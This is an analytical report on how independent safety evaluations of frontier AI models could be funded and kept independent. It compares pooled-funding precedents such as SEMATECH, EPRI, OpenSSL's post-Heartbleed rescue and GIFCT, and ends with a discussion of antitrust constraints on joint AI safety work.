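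METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. An evaluator that bargains alone has little power over a company that can choose another evaluator or none. Large donations can let METR work without OpenAI's money, but METR would still need OpenAI to grant access to its training runs.

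### Six auditors by the end of the year

OpenAI said that these agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. According to Reuters, officials later met the six signatories, who agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. The milestones Reuters lists include no test of an auditor's independence and no rule about payment. It is also unclear whether a six-week review of one set of tests would count as hiring an auditor.

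If each company hires its own evaluator, the evaluators will duplicate some of the work. Suppose that an evaluator needs 20 weeks of staff time to develop a way of checking a company's monitoring systems, and 10 more to apply it to each company. Six evaluators, each checking one company, would need 180 weeks in total if they worked separately, but 80 if they shared the method. This saving matters because skilled evaluators are scarce. As with shared tests, the saving is smaller if most of the time is spent applying the method.

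Developers can also get part of this saving without a common fund. METR's risk assessment of early 2026, which donors paid for, involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so METR could use what it learned at one company when it examined the next.

Separate contracts could weaken support for a common fund in another way. A company that has hired an auditor can say that it has kept its promise, and it has already paid for the testing it wanted. It would then compare its contribution with the small extra benefit of joining the fund rather than with the full cost of an audit. This could make the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI harder to finance if it offers a similar service.

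Having several evaluators also provides some safety. ITPro reported that misconfigurations at one testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A fund that sent the same firm to every developer would spread that firm's mistakes across the industry. A fund that paid several firms could avoid this, though it would give up some of the saving from shared methods.

The better argument for a common fund is that a developer that hires its own auditor can choose one that asks for less access or has a reputation for mild reports. Evaluators can see which of them get hired again, so the developer doesn't have to demand a favourable result. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

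### What independence would require

On September 18, six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, sets five conditions:

1. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
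2. Each company should bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect specific interests, such as security and customers' privacy.
4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue if a report embarrasses the company.
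5. Their access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

OpenAI's agreements clearly meet the demand for several evaluators but not the demand for access. Transluce's terms also conflict with the condition on publication. The letter allows ordinary fees, so Anthropic could pay Faculty as long as Accenture did no other significant business with Anthropic. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet in a two-party contract, because the company that might want to retaliate also decides whether to renew. The letter leaves open what kind of funding would solve this.

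In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's members would fail a serious test of independence. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks whether the public would trust an environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell. He also cites METR's conflict-of-interest policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in an assessment.

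In September 2026, the blogger Kevin Bass alleged that METR's money could be traced to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. METR's incomplete list of supporters names neither Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, nor its partner, Coefficient Giving. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large return would go to charity. The move removes the prospect of personal profit, but the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

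The Forum does not appear to have answered Bak-Coleman publicly, but people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, its 19-page standard for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) then criticised that standard too.

AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses people who have just left or are about to join. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about recent years as well. *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

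Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, where the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR had apparently made the job talks public even though the checklist didn't cover them. He also objects that the standard doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work.

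These ties are reasons for caution, but they don't show that any evaluator changed a finding. Many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at AI companies, so a ban on hiring former employees would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Longer disclosure periods would have few drawbacks.

### Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose to separate the company that pays from the choice of evaluator. They recall the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for it and overlooked signs of fraud. Their plan would work as follows:

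1. The Frontier Model Forum brings the founding companies together and provides the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund.
2. Each company pays in proportion to its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The suggested rate is 0.05%, and philanthropists can add to the total.
3. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
4. The fund decides which evaluators qualify, based on their record and security practices, and which methods they may use.
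5. The fund selects and pays an evaluator for each company, then replaces it after a set period.
6. Evaluators can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

At the suggested rate, a company that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million, and one that spent $19 billion would pay $9.5 million. Koivula and Tlaie say these amounts are similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. They are also about 20 to 100 times the $500,000 that each member of the Frontier Model Forum appears to pay in dues. A start-up that spent $20 million would pay $10,000. If these three companies were the only members, the largest company would pay 84% of the total.

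Capital spending is a questionable basis for the fee, because it depends on who owns the data centres. If two developers each use computing equipment worth $20 billion, the one that buys its equipment would owe $10 million, while the one that rents from a cloud company could owe almost nothing. A fee based on all spending on computing, including rent, would treat them more equally.

Koivula and Tlaie's plan, published in July 2025, cites the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management. But the fund's outside manager had announced its own closure a month earlier, which left the donors' own association in charge. A pooled fund would need a rule that keeps its donors from taking control when the manager leaves.

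The plan also doesn't require anyone to join. The fund could refuse to assess a company that didn't pay, but a company that wanted to avoid assessment would welcome this. Refusal would put pressure on companies only if customers, insurers or governments expected an independent report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to companies that pass an assessment, though they admit that the wide-reaching risks of AI make this difficult. The fund would also need companies to agree to give evaluators access to their systems, since paying an evaluator doesn't secure that access.

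METR might refuse money from a fund because it would still come from AI companies. The fund then could not pay one of the best-known evaluators, but it could still pay for things that METR uses, such as secure test environments.

### What small developers can expect

Evaluators don't appear to publish prices or waiting times for small developers, but salaries give some idea of the cost. At METR's highest advertised salary, six people working for four months, as Apollo's team did at OpenAI, would cost about $1 million, not including computing. A developer with annual revenue of $5 million would have to spend a fifth of it. Apollo may pay its staff much less, and a small developer may need a much shorter assessment, but few start-ups could afford work on the scale of Apollo's at OpenAI.

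Free assessments go mostly to the leading companies. METR lists 15 evaluations of particular models or groups of models from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. This is a sensible use of scarce time for an organisation that studies the most advanced systems, but it means a small developer can't count on being chosen.

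If a small developer publishes its model's weights, evaluators can test the model without negotiating access. They may still not do so, and the developer has no say in when they start. If they find a serious problem after release, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A small developer that keeps its weights private can delay a release, but it first has to persuade an evaluator to test the model.

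A common fund would help small developers only if it reserved some of its evaluators' time for them. If it divided the time in proportion to contributions, the start-up that paid $10,000 in the example above would get about 0.02% of it, or less than an hour from an evaluator who works 2,000 hours a year. The fund could instead give priority to the models that could do the most harm, whoever made them. The largest contributors would then pay for assessments of other companies' models, as they would for any shared safety good, and would also wait longer for their own.

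## Records of shared funding in other industries

AI developers have jointly funded safety work only since 2023, too short a time to show whether they will keep paying. Chip makers, electricity companies, software companies and online platforms have shared costs for much longer, and each group included companies of very different sizes.

### SEMATECH and its fee rule

In 1987, American chip makers that were losing market share to Japanese competitors formed SEMATECH, a research consortium for improving the machines and methods used to make chips. Its 14 founding members ranged from giants such as IBM and AT&T to specialists such as LSI Logic and Micron. Tech Monitor reported that the industry first planned to recruit 20 to 30 members, each paying 1% of its sales if the government matched the money. The Department of Defense agreed to pay half of a budget of about $200 million a year.

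Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that the members adopted a fee of 1% of each member's chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

| Annual chip sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| $4 billion | $15 million | 0.375% |

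The largest company in this table was 80 times the size of the smallest but paid only 15 times as much in dues. Members also sent engineers to SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. These engineers made up about 220 of its 400 technical staff.

Irwin and Klenow use a simple model to explain why a company would pay. They add a member's own research spending to the part of SEMATECH's research that it can use:

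effective research = own research + (1 + *m*) × *θ* × *S*

*S* is the members' total dues, and *m* is the number of dollars the government adds for each dollar of dues. *θ* measures how useful a dollar of SEMATECH's research is to a member, compared with a dollar the member spends on its own research.

With 14 equal members and a full match, a company that pays $1 gets access to $28 of research. Membership therefore pays for itself if *θ* is above 1/28, or about 4 cents on the dollar. But a company that gives an optional extra dollar adds only $2 to the total, so that dollar pays for itself only if *θ* is above 50 cents. Irwin and Klenow reason that *θ* must have been well below 36 cents, because at that level members would have stopped doing their own research.

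On these assumptions, a company had good reason to pay the entry fee and no reason to give more. Irwin and Klenow conclude that SEMATECH needed a minimum contribution because members would otherwise have paid almost nothing and relied on one another. Under the fee rule, companies made one large decision about whether to belong instead of a series of small decisions about how much to give.

### What members gained

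Irwin and Klenow compared members' research spending with that of other American chip companies, using accounts from 71 companies between 1970 and 1993. They estimate that SEMATECH led its members to spend about $300 million a year less on research, including their dues. The dues came to about $100 million, so if the estimate is right, members cut their own research by about $400 million a year, four times what they paid in dues and twice SEMATECH's budget.

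The estimate is fragile because the data covered only 6 of the 14 founding members, and *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. The paper also rejects the conclusion that members joined mainly to avoid duplicating research. In some economic models, companies that agree on joint research budgets spend less even when nobody was duplicating anything, so we can't tell from a fall in spending why they joined.

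Intel estimated that better production saved it $200 million to $300 million, and it paid about $17 million a year in return. That payment is above the $15 million ceiling, so it may include staff costs. According to Flamm and Wang, members had not tracked their benefits consistently, so such figures are rough guesses by companies that had already decided to stay.

Some benefits cost very little and went only to members. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* describes an exercise in which members submitted about 50 measures of their factories' performance. Each company could recognise its own figures in the results but not the others'. One member found it was paying more for electricity than all the others and used the data to negotiate a lower price. AI developers could compare their safety testing in the same way without revealing which company had the worst results.

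Accounts conflict on whether SEMATECH's members sent their best engineers to Austin. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) reported that the companies would not commit their best people. CSIS writes that many members did send their most talented engineers, partly because SEMATECH's chief executives pressed them to. Members' representatives rated the engineers highly when the US Congress's audit office asked them, but their own companies had chosen those engineers. CSIS also holds SEMATECH up as a model for a new consortium, whereas the newspaper was reporting on a troubled organisation at the time. Practice may have varied between companies, and outsiders had a measure of the cash dues but not of the engineers' quality.

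### Small chip makers stayed out

For *Federal Research* (1992), GAO interviewed executives of ten chip makers that had not joined. Most said their companies were relatively small and couldn't afford the $1 million minimum. Irwin and Klenow report that Cypress Semiconductor and other small companies also objected to losing their best engineers for a year or more. A company with one outstanding engineer gives up much more by sending that person away than IBM does by sending one of its own.

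Because of the minimum dues, small companies that joined would have paid a larger share of their sales than larger members, yet they would have had little influence over the research, which the larger members would design. GAO suggested an associate membership that would give small companies access to parts of the programme. Four of the ten executives said that information about the research, or access to seminars and technical papers, would help them most, and SEMATECH could have provided this cheaply.

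GAO was unsure that lower dues would bring the ten companies into SEMATECH. It cited a warning from the president of VLSI Research, a firm of industry analysts, that companies would free ride if outsiders got the same benefits as members. Five of the ten executives thought SEMATECH was improving the industry's competitive position to at least a moderate extent, although their companies generally got little or nothing from its research. Cypress's chief executive, T. J. Rodgers, also opposed joint ventures of this kind on principle, so the fee was probably not his only objection.

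SEMATECH could operate without small companies because its members had about 80% of American chip-making capacity. A fund for AI safety testing would have more reason to include them, since a small developer's model could cause an accident that harms everyone.

### Why members left

At first, SEMATECH kept much of its work from outsiders. A supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license the consortium's inventions during the first two years. Suppliers disliked the sales ban because they needed to sell to as many chip makers as possible, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991. Members could still order new machines first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months.

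SEMATECH had planned to perfect production methods in its own factory, but it shifted funding to American equipment suppliers because they were losing so much business. The suppliers received about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, compared with less than $30 million two years earlier.

According to Irwin and Klenow, LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. Flamm and Wang date all three departures to 1992. The three companies complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies.

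The departing companies' complaint fits the theory of club goods. A production method that only members know gives them a much larger advantage over other chip makers than a better machine that anyone can buy a few months later. But the companies objected to the new direction, not to the loss of exclusive rights, so this explanation is an inference from the timing.

Members also differed in what they could gain. Flamm and Wang summarise a dissertation by John Horrigan, who studied how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares rose strongly for members that made chips and also built computers or other systems with them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. The announcements had little effect on the shares of specialist chip makers, a group that included Intel, LSI Logic and Micron. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members gained, as free riders would.

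### After the government stopped paying

Federal money for SEMATECH ended in 1996, by mutual agreement. Flamm and Wang report that the remaining members then paid more than before. An undated article by Tech Monitor, apparently from 1998, gives a budget of around $140 million, all of it private. Industry had paid about $100 million when the government was matching its dues, so the increase replaced at most 40% of the lost subsidy. Some of the increase probably came from foreign companies, which SEMATECH had begun to admit.

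The standard model of voluntary contributions predicts that companies would have replaced nearly all of the subsidy. SEMATECH's members replaced much less, but they kept paying after the public money ended.

Motorola used its size to bargain with SEMATECH. It was paying $20 million a year, a seventh of the budget, when it gave the required two years' notice. It said it would leave unless SEMATECH's research moved closer to its interests, which it thought had lost ground since foreign members joined. SEMATECH planned talks to keep it. A company paying the minimum could also have given notice, but few people would have tried to change the research programme to keep it. The notice period helped both sides by giving SEMATECH time to negotiate before it lost the money.

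Some companies also rejoined after leaving. Samsung and LG left one of the international projects because they were short of money, according to Semiconductor Digest, and Samsung later rejoined SEMATECH. LSI must have rejoined too, since a Federal Register notice (2015) lists it among companies that had withdrawn more recently.

SEMATECH lasted as an independent body until 2015. Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?* describes how Intel's departure became public in March, and how Samsung and TSMC then left. In May a public university in New York absorbed what remained. Three explanations have some support:

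- By 2015 only a few companies could afford to make the most advanced chips. An analyst argued in SemiWiki's *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?* that three or four giants, each able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a project, had less reason to share costs than 50 to 100 smaller companies did.
- A former member blamed a new funding arrangement with New York State, which had reduced the companies' control over the research.
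- Intel, Samsung and TSMC also belonged to Imec, a research centre in Belgium, so they could leave SEMATECH without giving up joint research.

The first explanation matters most for AI, because the leading developers are also few and rich. But the companies are members of Imec, which suggests that even very large companies will share costs when they value the work and can influence it.

### Electricity companies and the Electric Power Research Institute

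American electricity companies have paid for joint research through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) since 1972. They had earlier run joint projects through committees that met a few times a year, but the work became too large and technical for that. Pressure from Congress for an energy research institution helped persuade them to set up a permanent body, according to an account published by the National Academies. Their voluntary payments, like the AI companies' White House commitments, followed a threat of government action.

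EPRI first charged each company by a fixed formula that combined its number of customers, the power it generated and its revenue. Using three measures made the fee harder to distort than one based on revenue alone. For example, a company that bought most of its electricity from others would have high revenue but generate little of its own.

The formula attracted companies of all sizes. In 1984 EPRI had 473 members, including large investor-owned companies, city utilities and rural cooperatives. Together the members delivered about 70% of the country's electricity, according to the EPRI Journal (1985). Membership was voluntary, and the companies that supplied the other 30% could still benefit from research that EPRI published or that improved the equipment on sale.

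Most of these companies had two advantages that AI developers lack. They were local monopolies, so a discovery that helped a utility in Ohio did not take customers from one in Florida. State regulators also let them recover research costs through customers' bills, so a utility that paid $3 million in dues could raise its prices slightly and keep the same profit. EPRI's early record is therefore evidence that companies will pay for shared work when their customers bear the cost.

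In the 1990s, federal and state authorities began to open electricity markets to competition. GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998) explains that this put research funding at risk because a company can't count on recovering its research costs once competition sets the price of electricity. A company that pays $3 million in dues when a rival doesn't has to charge more than the rival or accept a lower profit, and its dues may also fund research that helps the rival. Utilities' research budgets fell enough to worry their research managers. Some managers and officials proposed a compulsory charge on all electricity entering the transmission network, which would have fallen on every company equally.

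EPRI survived, but it no longer relies on one fee for everything, and a utility can now buy only the research it wants. A price list filed with the Kentucky Public Service Commission in 2025 shows separate prices for each research programme. It lists membership of a programme on advanced power plants and carbon capture at $43,306, with a second figure of $36,810, and an additional study of one type of power plant at $100,000.

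This makes members less likely to leave over research they don't need, which was the complaint of the companies that left SEMATECH. But unpopular programmes can collapse. If 60 utilities equally share a programme that costs $6 million a year, each pays $100,000. If 20 drop out, the price rises to $150,000, and more may follow. Work that helps everyone a little, such as basic safety research, is especially vulnerable because no single buyer wants it very much.

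EPRI still has wide support. Its members account for about 90% of American utilities' revenue, according to EnergyTech's undated profile *Electric Power Research Institute*. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1984 figure of 70%, which is a share of electricity, not revenue. It also doesn't show that members pay as much as they once did, because a utility can be a member without buying every programme.

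### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In 2014 more than half of the world's web servers relied on it, according to Dark Reading's *After Heartbleed, Tech Giants Fund Open Source Security*, yet it received only about $2,000 a year in donations. The rest of its money came from support contracts. Krawczyk of Digital Trends reported that its total income had never passed $1 million a year and that it had one full-time worker.

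In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. The publicity brought in about $9,000 in donations that week, according to SDxCentral (2014). That was more than four times the usual annual total, but only enough to pay a programmer for a short time. The telecoms company Nokia Solutions and Networks then pledged OpenSSL's largest contribution to that point, spread over two years.

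The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports free software, organised a much larger response by persuading 13 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon's cloud business, to pledge at least $100,000 a year each for at least three years. This Core Infrastructure Initiative began with $3.9 million for OpenSSL and other neglected projects, according to an Ars Technica report republished by MacSurfer. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced that five more companies had joined by the end of May. If they pledged the same amount, the total rose to $5.4 million.

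Any one of these companies could have paid for OpenSSL earlier. The theory of a dominant contributor predicts that one of them would have, since a serious flaw could cost a large internet company far more than two programmers' salaries. One possible reason none did is that OpenSSL had many rich users and no obvious payer, so each could wait for another to pay.

A simpler explanation is that few managers knew how little money OpenSSL had. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, said that most companies agreed almost before he had finished asking, and that they should have done it three years earlier. If free riding had been the main obstacle, he would probably have met more resistance. But he asked when refusing would have looked bad, so their quick agreement is weak evidence of what they would have done without a crisis.

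Equal pledges made the appeal simple because $100,000 was small enough for each company to accept at once, whereas a fee based on revenue would have required them to agree on a formula. But an amount that the least willing company will accept is far less than the largest could afford.

The money paid for two people to work full-time on OpenSSL for three years and for a security audit. The Linux Foundation identified the two as Steve Henson and Andy Polyakov, and said the funding also made possible the OpenSSL team's first meeting in 15 years. OpenSSL (2023) expressed gratitude for the support but called it a "short-term interim measure". The project then tried selling specific features and support for particular platforms, but this did not bring in reliable income. By 2023 it had corporate sponsors and smaller donors, whose gifts varied from year to year.

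The companies' wider effort outlasted their support for OpenSSL's two developers. In 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the Core Infrastructure Initiative into a new body, the Open Source Security Foundation, which also charges members. In 2021 it announced commitments of $10 million a year. This growth doesn't guarantee steady money for any one project. The sponsor of the Inspect Evals test library similarly gave too little for maintenance. A body that funds AI evaluation tools could set aside part of its income to maintain old ones before it considers new projects.

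### Large and small platforms in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube formed the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, when governments were pressing them to remove terrorist propaganda faster. Its main shared tool is a database of "hashes", short codes that a program calculates from an image or video. When one platform finds a beheading video, it can add the video's hash to the database. Another platform can calculate the hashes of new uploads and review any that match, without receiving the original video.

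A small platform that adds 50 hashes to a large platform's 10,000 can check uploads against all of them, so it gets far more than it contributes, as Olson expected of small members. It also benefits from the work of large companies' moderation teams, which it could never afford to hire itself.

The large founders supplied most of the early money and much of the technology, and they had several reasons to let small platforms use the technology. A terrorist group that can't post a video on YouTube may put it on a small file-sharing site and spread the link through Facebook, so helping the small site remove the video makes Facebook's work easier. Adding a small platform costs little because the database already exists. The founders could also show governments that they were helping the rest of the industry.

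AI developers have a weaker version of the same interest. If one developer's model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the attacker may turn to a model with poorer safeguards and use it against the first developer or its customers. Developers could share warnings about jailbreaks the way hashes are shared, but each would still have to test its own model.

The hashes are a club good, and GIFCT does not admit every company that applies. Members must meet conditions such as banning terrorist content in their rules and publishing reports about their moderation. A safety body could set similar conditions, letting a small AI developer pay little or nothing if it published its test results.

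GIFCT was still growing eight years after it began. Its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists a record seven new members: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. Anthropic's decision shows that an AI developer will join another industry's safety body when the problem concerns it. But the number of new members is a poor measure of financial health, because a body can add many small members while still depending on the same few large companies for money. It would then be in financial trouble if one of those companies left.

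### Two bodies that companies can't easily leave

American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every operator of a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it and pays dues. INPO's teams inspect the plants, grade them and share lessons from accidents and near misses. The operators have an unusually strong common interest, because a disaster at one plant could lead the government to close the others.

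Nuclear operators also have outside reasons to stay in INPO. The industry's insurer takes INPO's assessments into account, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down, so an operator that left would risk higher insurance costs and closer attention from the regulator. INPO's long life is therefore evidence that voluntary inspection can last when a powerful insurer and regulator back it. AI developers share the fear that one company's accident will bring strict rules for everyone, but no insurer or regulator yet has comparable power over them.

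Membership in FINRA, the brokers' regulator that inspired plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is compulsory for most firms. For its main annual fee, the smallest firms pay a fixed amount, and larger firms also pay a different percentage on each higher band of their revenue. A giant firm usually pays more dollars than a medium-sized firm but a smaller share of its revenue, because much of its revenue falls in bands with low percentages. FINRA also charges for each registered employee and for trading activity.

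This resembles SEMATECH's floor and ceiling, but SEMATECH membership was voluntary. A small chip maker that thought $1 million was too much could stay out, while a small broker has to pay FINRA's fees or leave most of the business. FINRA can therefore choose a fee rule without worrying much about departures, but a voluntary body has to keep each company's fee below what membership is worth to that company.

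### The cases side by side

| Body | Fee rule | Outside pressure | Can it shut out non-payers? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | 1% of chip sales, from $1 million to $15 million (original rule) | Japanese competition, matching federal money until 1996 | Strongly at first, weakly after 1991 | 1987–2015 as an independent body |
| EPRI | Formula based on size, later prices by programme | Pressure from Congress, regulators who let utilities pass on costs | Partly | Since 1972 |
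| Core Infrastructure Initiative | Equal pledges of at least $100,000 a year | Publicity after Heartbleed | No, the software is free | 2014–2020, then part of a larger body |
| GIFCT | Founders supplied most of the early money | Governments' demands about terrorist content | Yes, for the hash database | Since 2017 |
| INPO | Dues from every operator | Insurer and nuclear regulator | Yes, but all operators belong | Since 1979 |
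| FINRA | Percentages by revenue band, plus other charges | Legal duty to belong | Yes, by barring firms from the business | Since 2007, with a predecessor from 1939 |

All six bodies began under pressure from a crisis, a competitor or a government, but payments could continue after the pressure eased. American chip makers had recovered from the Japanese challenge by the time SEMATECH's federal money ended, yet its members went on paying for nearly two decades. SEMATECH already had a staff, a research programme and benefits that members would lose by leaving. OpenSSL's rescuers, by contrast, had promised funding for a few years and could read and use the software whether or not they renewed it.

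No single fee rule explains the differences. SEMATECH and EPRI both charged by size for years, and both later had members who did not want to pay for the whole programme. EPRI began selling the parts separately, while SEMATECH kept a common programme and had to negotiate its contents with its largest members. This suggests that developers funding a body to test AI models may argue more about what their fees fund than about how to divide the cost.

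### Bodies that never formed

These cases are a biased sample, because organisations that last leave more records than those that fail at the start. U.S. Memories, a planned cooperative for making computer memory chips, failed early but left a record. Seven companies, including IBM, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, announced it in 1989 with a $1 billion business plan. Its president, Sanford Kane, spent seven months looking for more investors and found none, even after the organisers cut the plan by nearly two-thirds. The venture closed in January 1990, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Memories Folds Up, Cites Lack of Interest* (1990) reported.

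U.S. Memories came from the same industry as SEMATECH at almost the same time, and all seven of its backers were founding members of SEMATECH. It faced the same Japanese competition and failed, so fear of that competition was not enough to make American companies cooperate. A study of SEMATECH alone would suggest that it was. U.S. Memories had no matching federal money, needed much more capital than SEMATECH, and would have made products for sale instead of doing research. Memory chips also became cheap and plentiful while it was looking for investors, and buyers lost interest in securing a new supply.

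Comparing two ventures can't separate these causes, and the history of each body presents the same problem. SEMATECH relaxed its exclusive rights, moved money to equipment makers and lost its first members within about two years. EPRI's members faced competition while they were reorganising their businesses, and some were giving up power generation altogether. To isolate the effect of a fee rule, researchers would need similar industries that differed only in how they charged their members.

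Companies' stated reasons for leaving are also unreliable. A company in financial trouble may prefer to blame the research programme, and one that plans to free ride has no reason to say so. Wilfred Corrigan, the chairman of both LSI Logic and the U.S. Memories cooperative, said the cooperative's failure showed that American companies were unwilling to band together, but LSI Logic left SEMATECH two years later.

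## Legal and competitive obstacles that participants report

Anthropic has said since at least 2024 that antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, creates uncertainty about joint safety work. That year it asked US regulators for guidance on what was lawful, as Felstead reports in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to work together on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

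The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lehane was describing safety talks that had been going on for several weeks, while Amodei also wanted rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development, which is legally much riskier. Neither was discussing joint payment for tests. Each company also stood to benefit from its answer. OpenAI could hardly say that its current talks needed permission it didn't have, and Anthropic could blame the law if cooperation failed.

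### Which joint acts are risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide markets. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The table applies this distinction to AI testing, drawing on Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a guide for companies.

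| Joint act | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods, jailbreaks and incident reports | Low | The information is technical and doesn't cover prices or plans |
| Funding research or a shared test environment | Low | Members still decide separately what to sell |
| Sharing results for unreleased models | Moderate | Rivals learn about capabilities and launch plans |
| Setting a test that every model must pass before release | Moderate to high | The test affects which products reach the market |
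| Agreeing on release dates or a joint pause | High | Courts may treat it as a limit on output |
| Refusing to certify a rival's model without good reason | High | It shuts out a competitor |

Koivula and Tlaie's plan bases fees on capital spending, so a company that saw a rival's bill could work out how much the rival had spent. Investment in training is the kind of information that Mondaq warns competitors about discussing. An outside accountant could prevent this disclosure by collecting the figures and sending each company only its own bill.

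The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research extra protection under antitrust law. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and a venture that loses a lawsuit can owe actual damages instead of triple damages. To get this limit on damages, the venture must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). SEMATECH filed such notices when members joined or left.

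The act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, categories that include most shared evaluation work. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes it as only partial protection for developers that want to slow down together. In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them.

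Courts also tolerate most private standards, according to *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), a post by the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp on his blog, The Monopoly Problem. It describes a failed challenge to a sanitation body that had rejected a company's commercial refrigerator. The court said that a challenger must show either discrimination or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable." Makers of steel electrical conduit did behave that way in another case, when they organised votes in a fire-safety body to reject plastic conduit whatever its merits.

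These cases matter for joint funding because excluding non-payers is one of the main ways to keep members paying. A testing body has a good defence if it refuses a company that won't pay the standard fee, but a much weaker one if it refuses a rival that is willing to pay, especially if customers expect its certificate. In September 2025 Gail Slater, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, said her staff were watching for conduct that cut AI companies off from key inputs, according to CNA's *Trump's AI plan supports antitrust enforcement, DOJ official says*.

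### Official reassurance and private lawsuits

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on joint work between companies, which described "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical essay on AI companies' joint safety work, says the agencies took public comments on new guidelines from February to May 2026. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

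Officials have told developers that ordinary safety work is lawful. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, said in September 2026 that the department might update a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies they could share technical information about cyberattacks. He also said that any leading developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one, as Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported.

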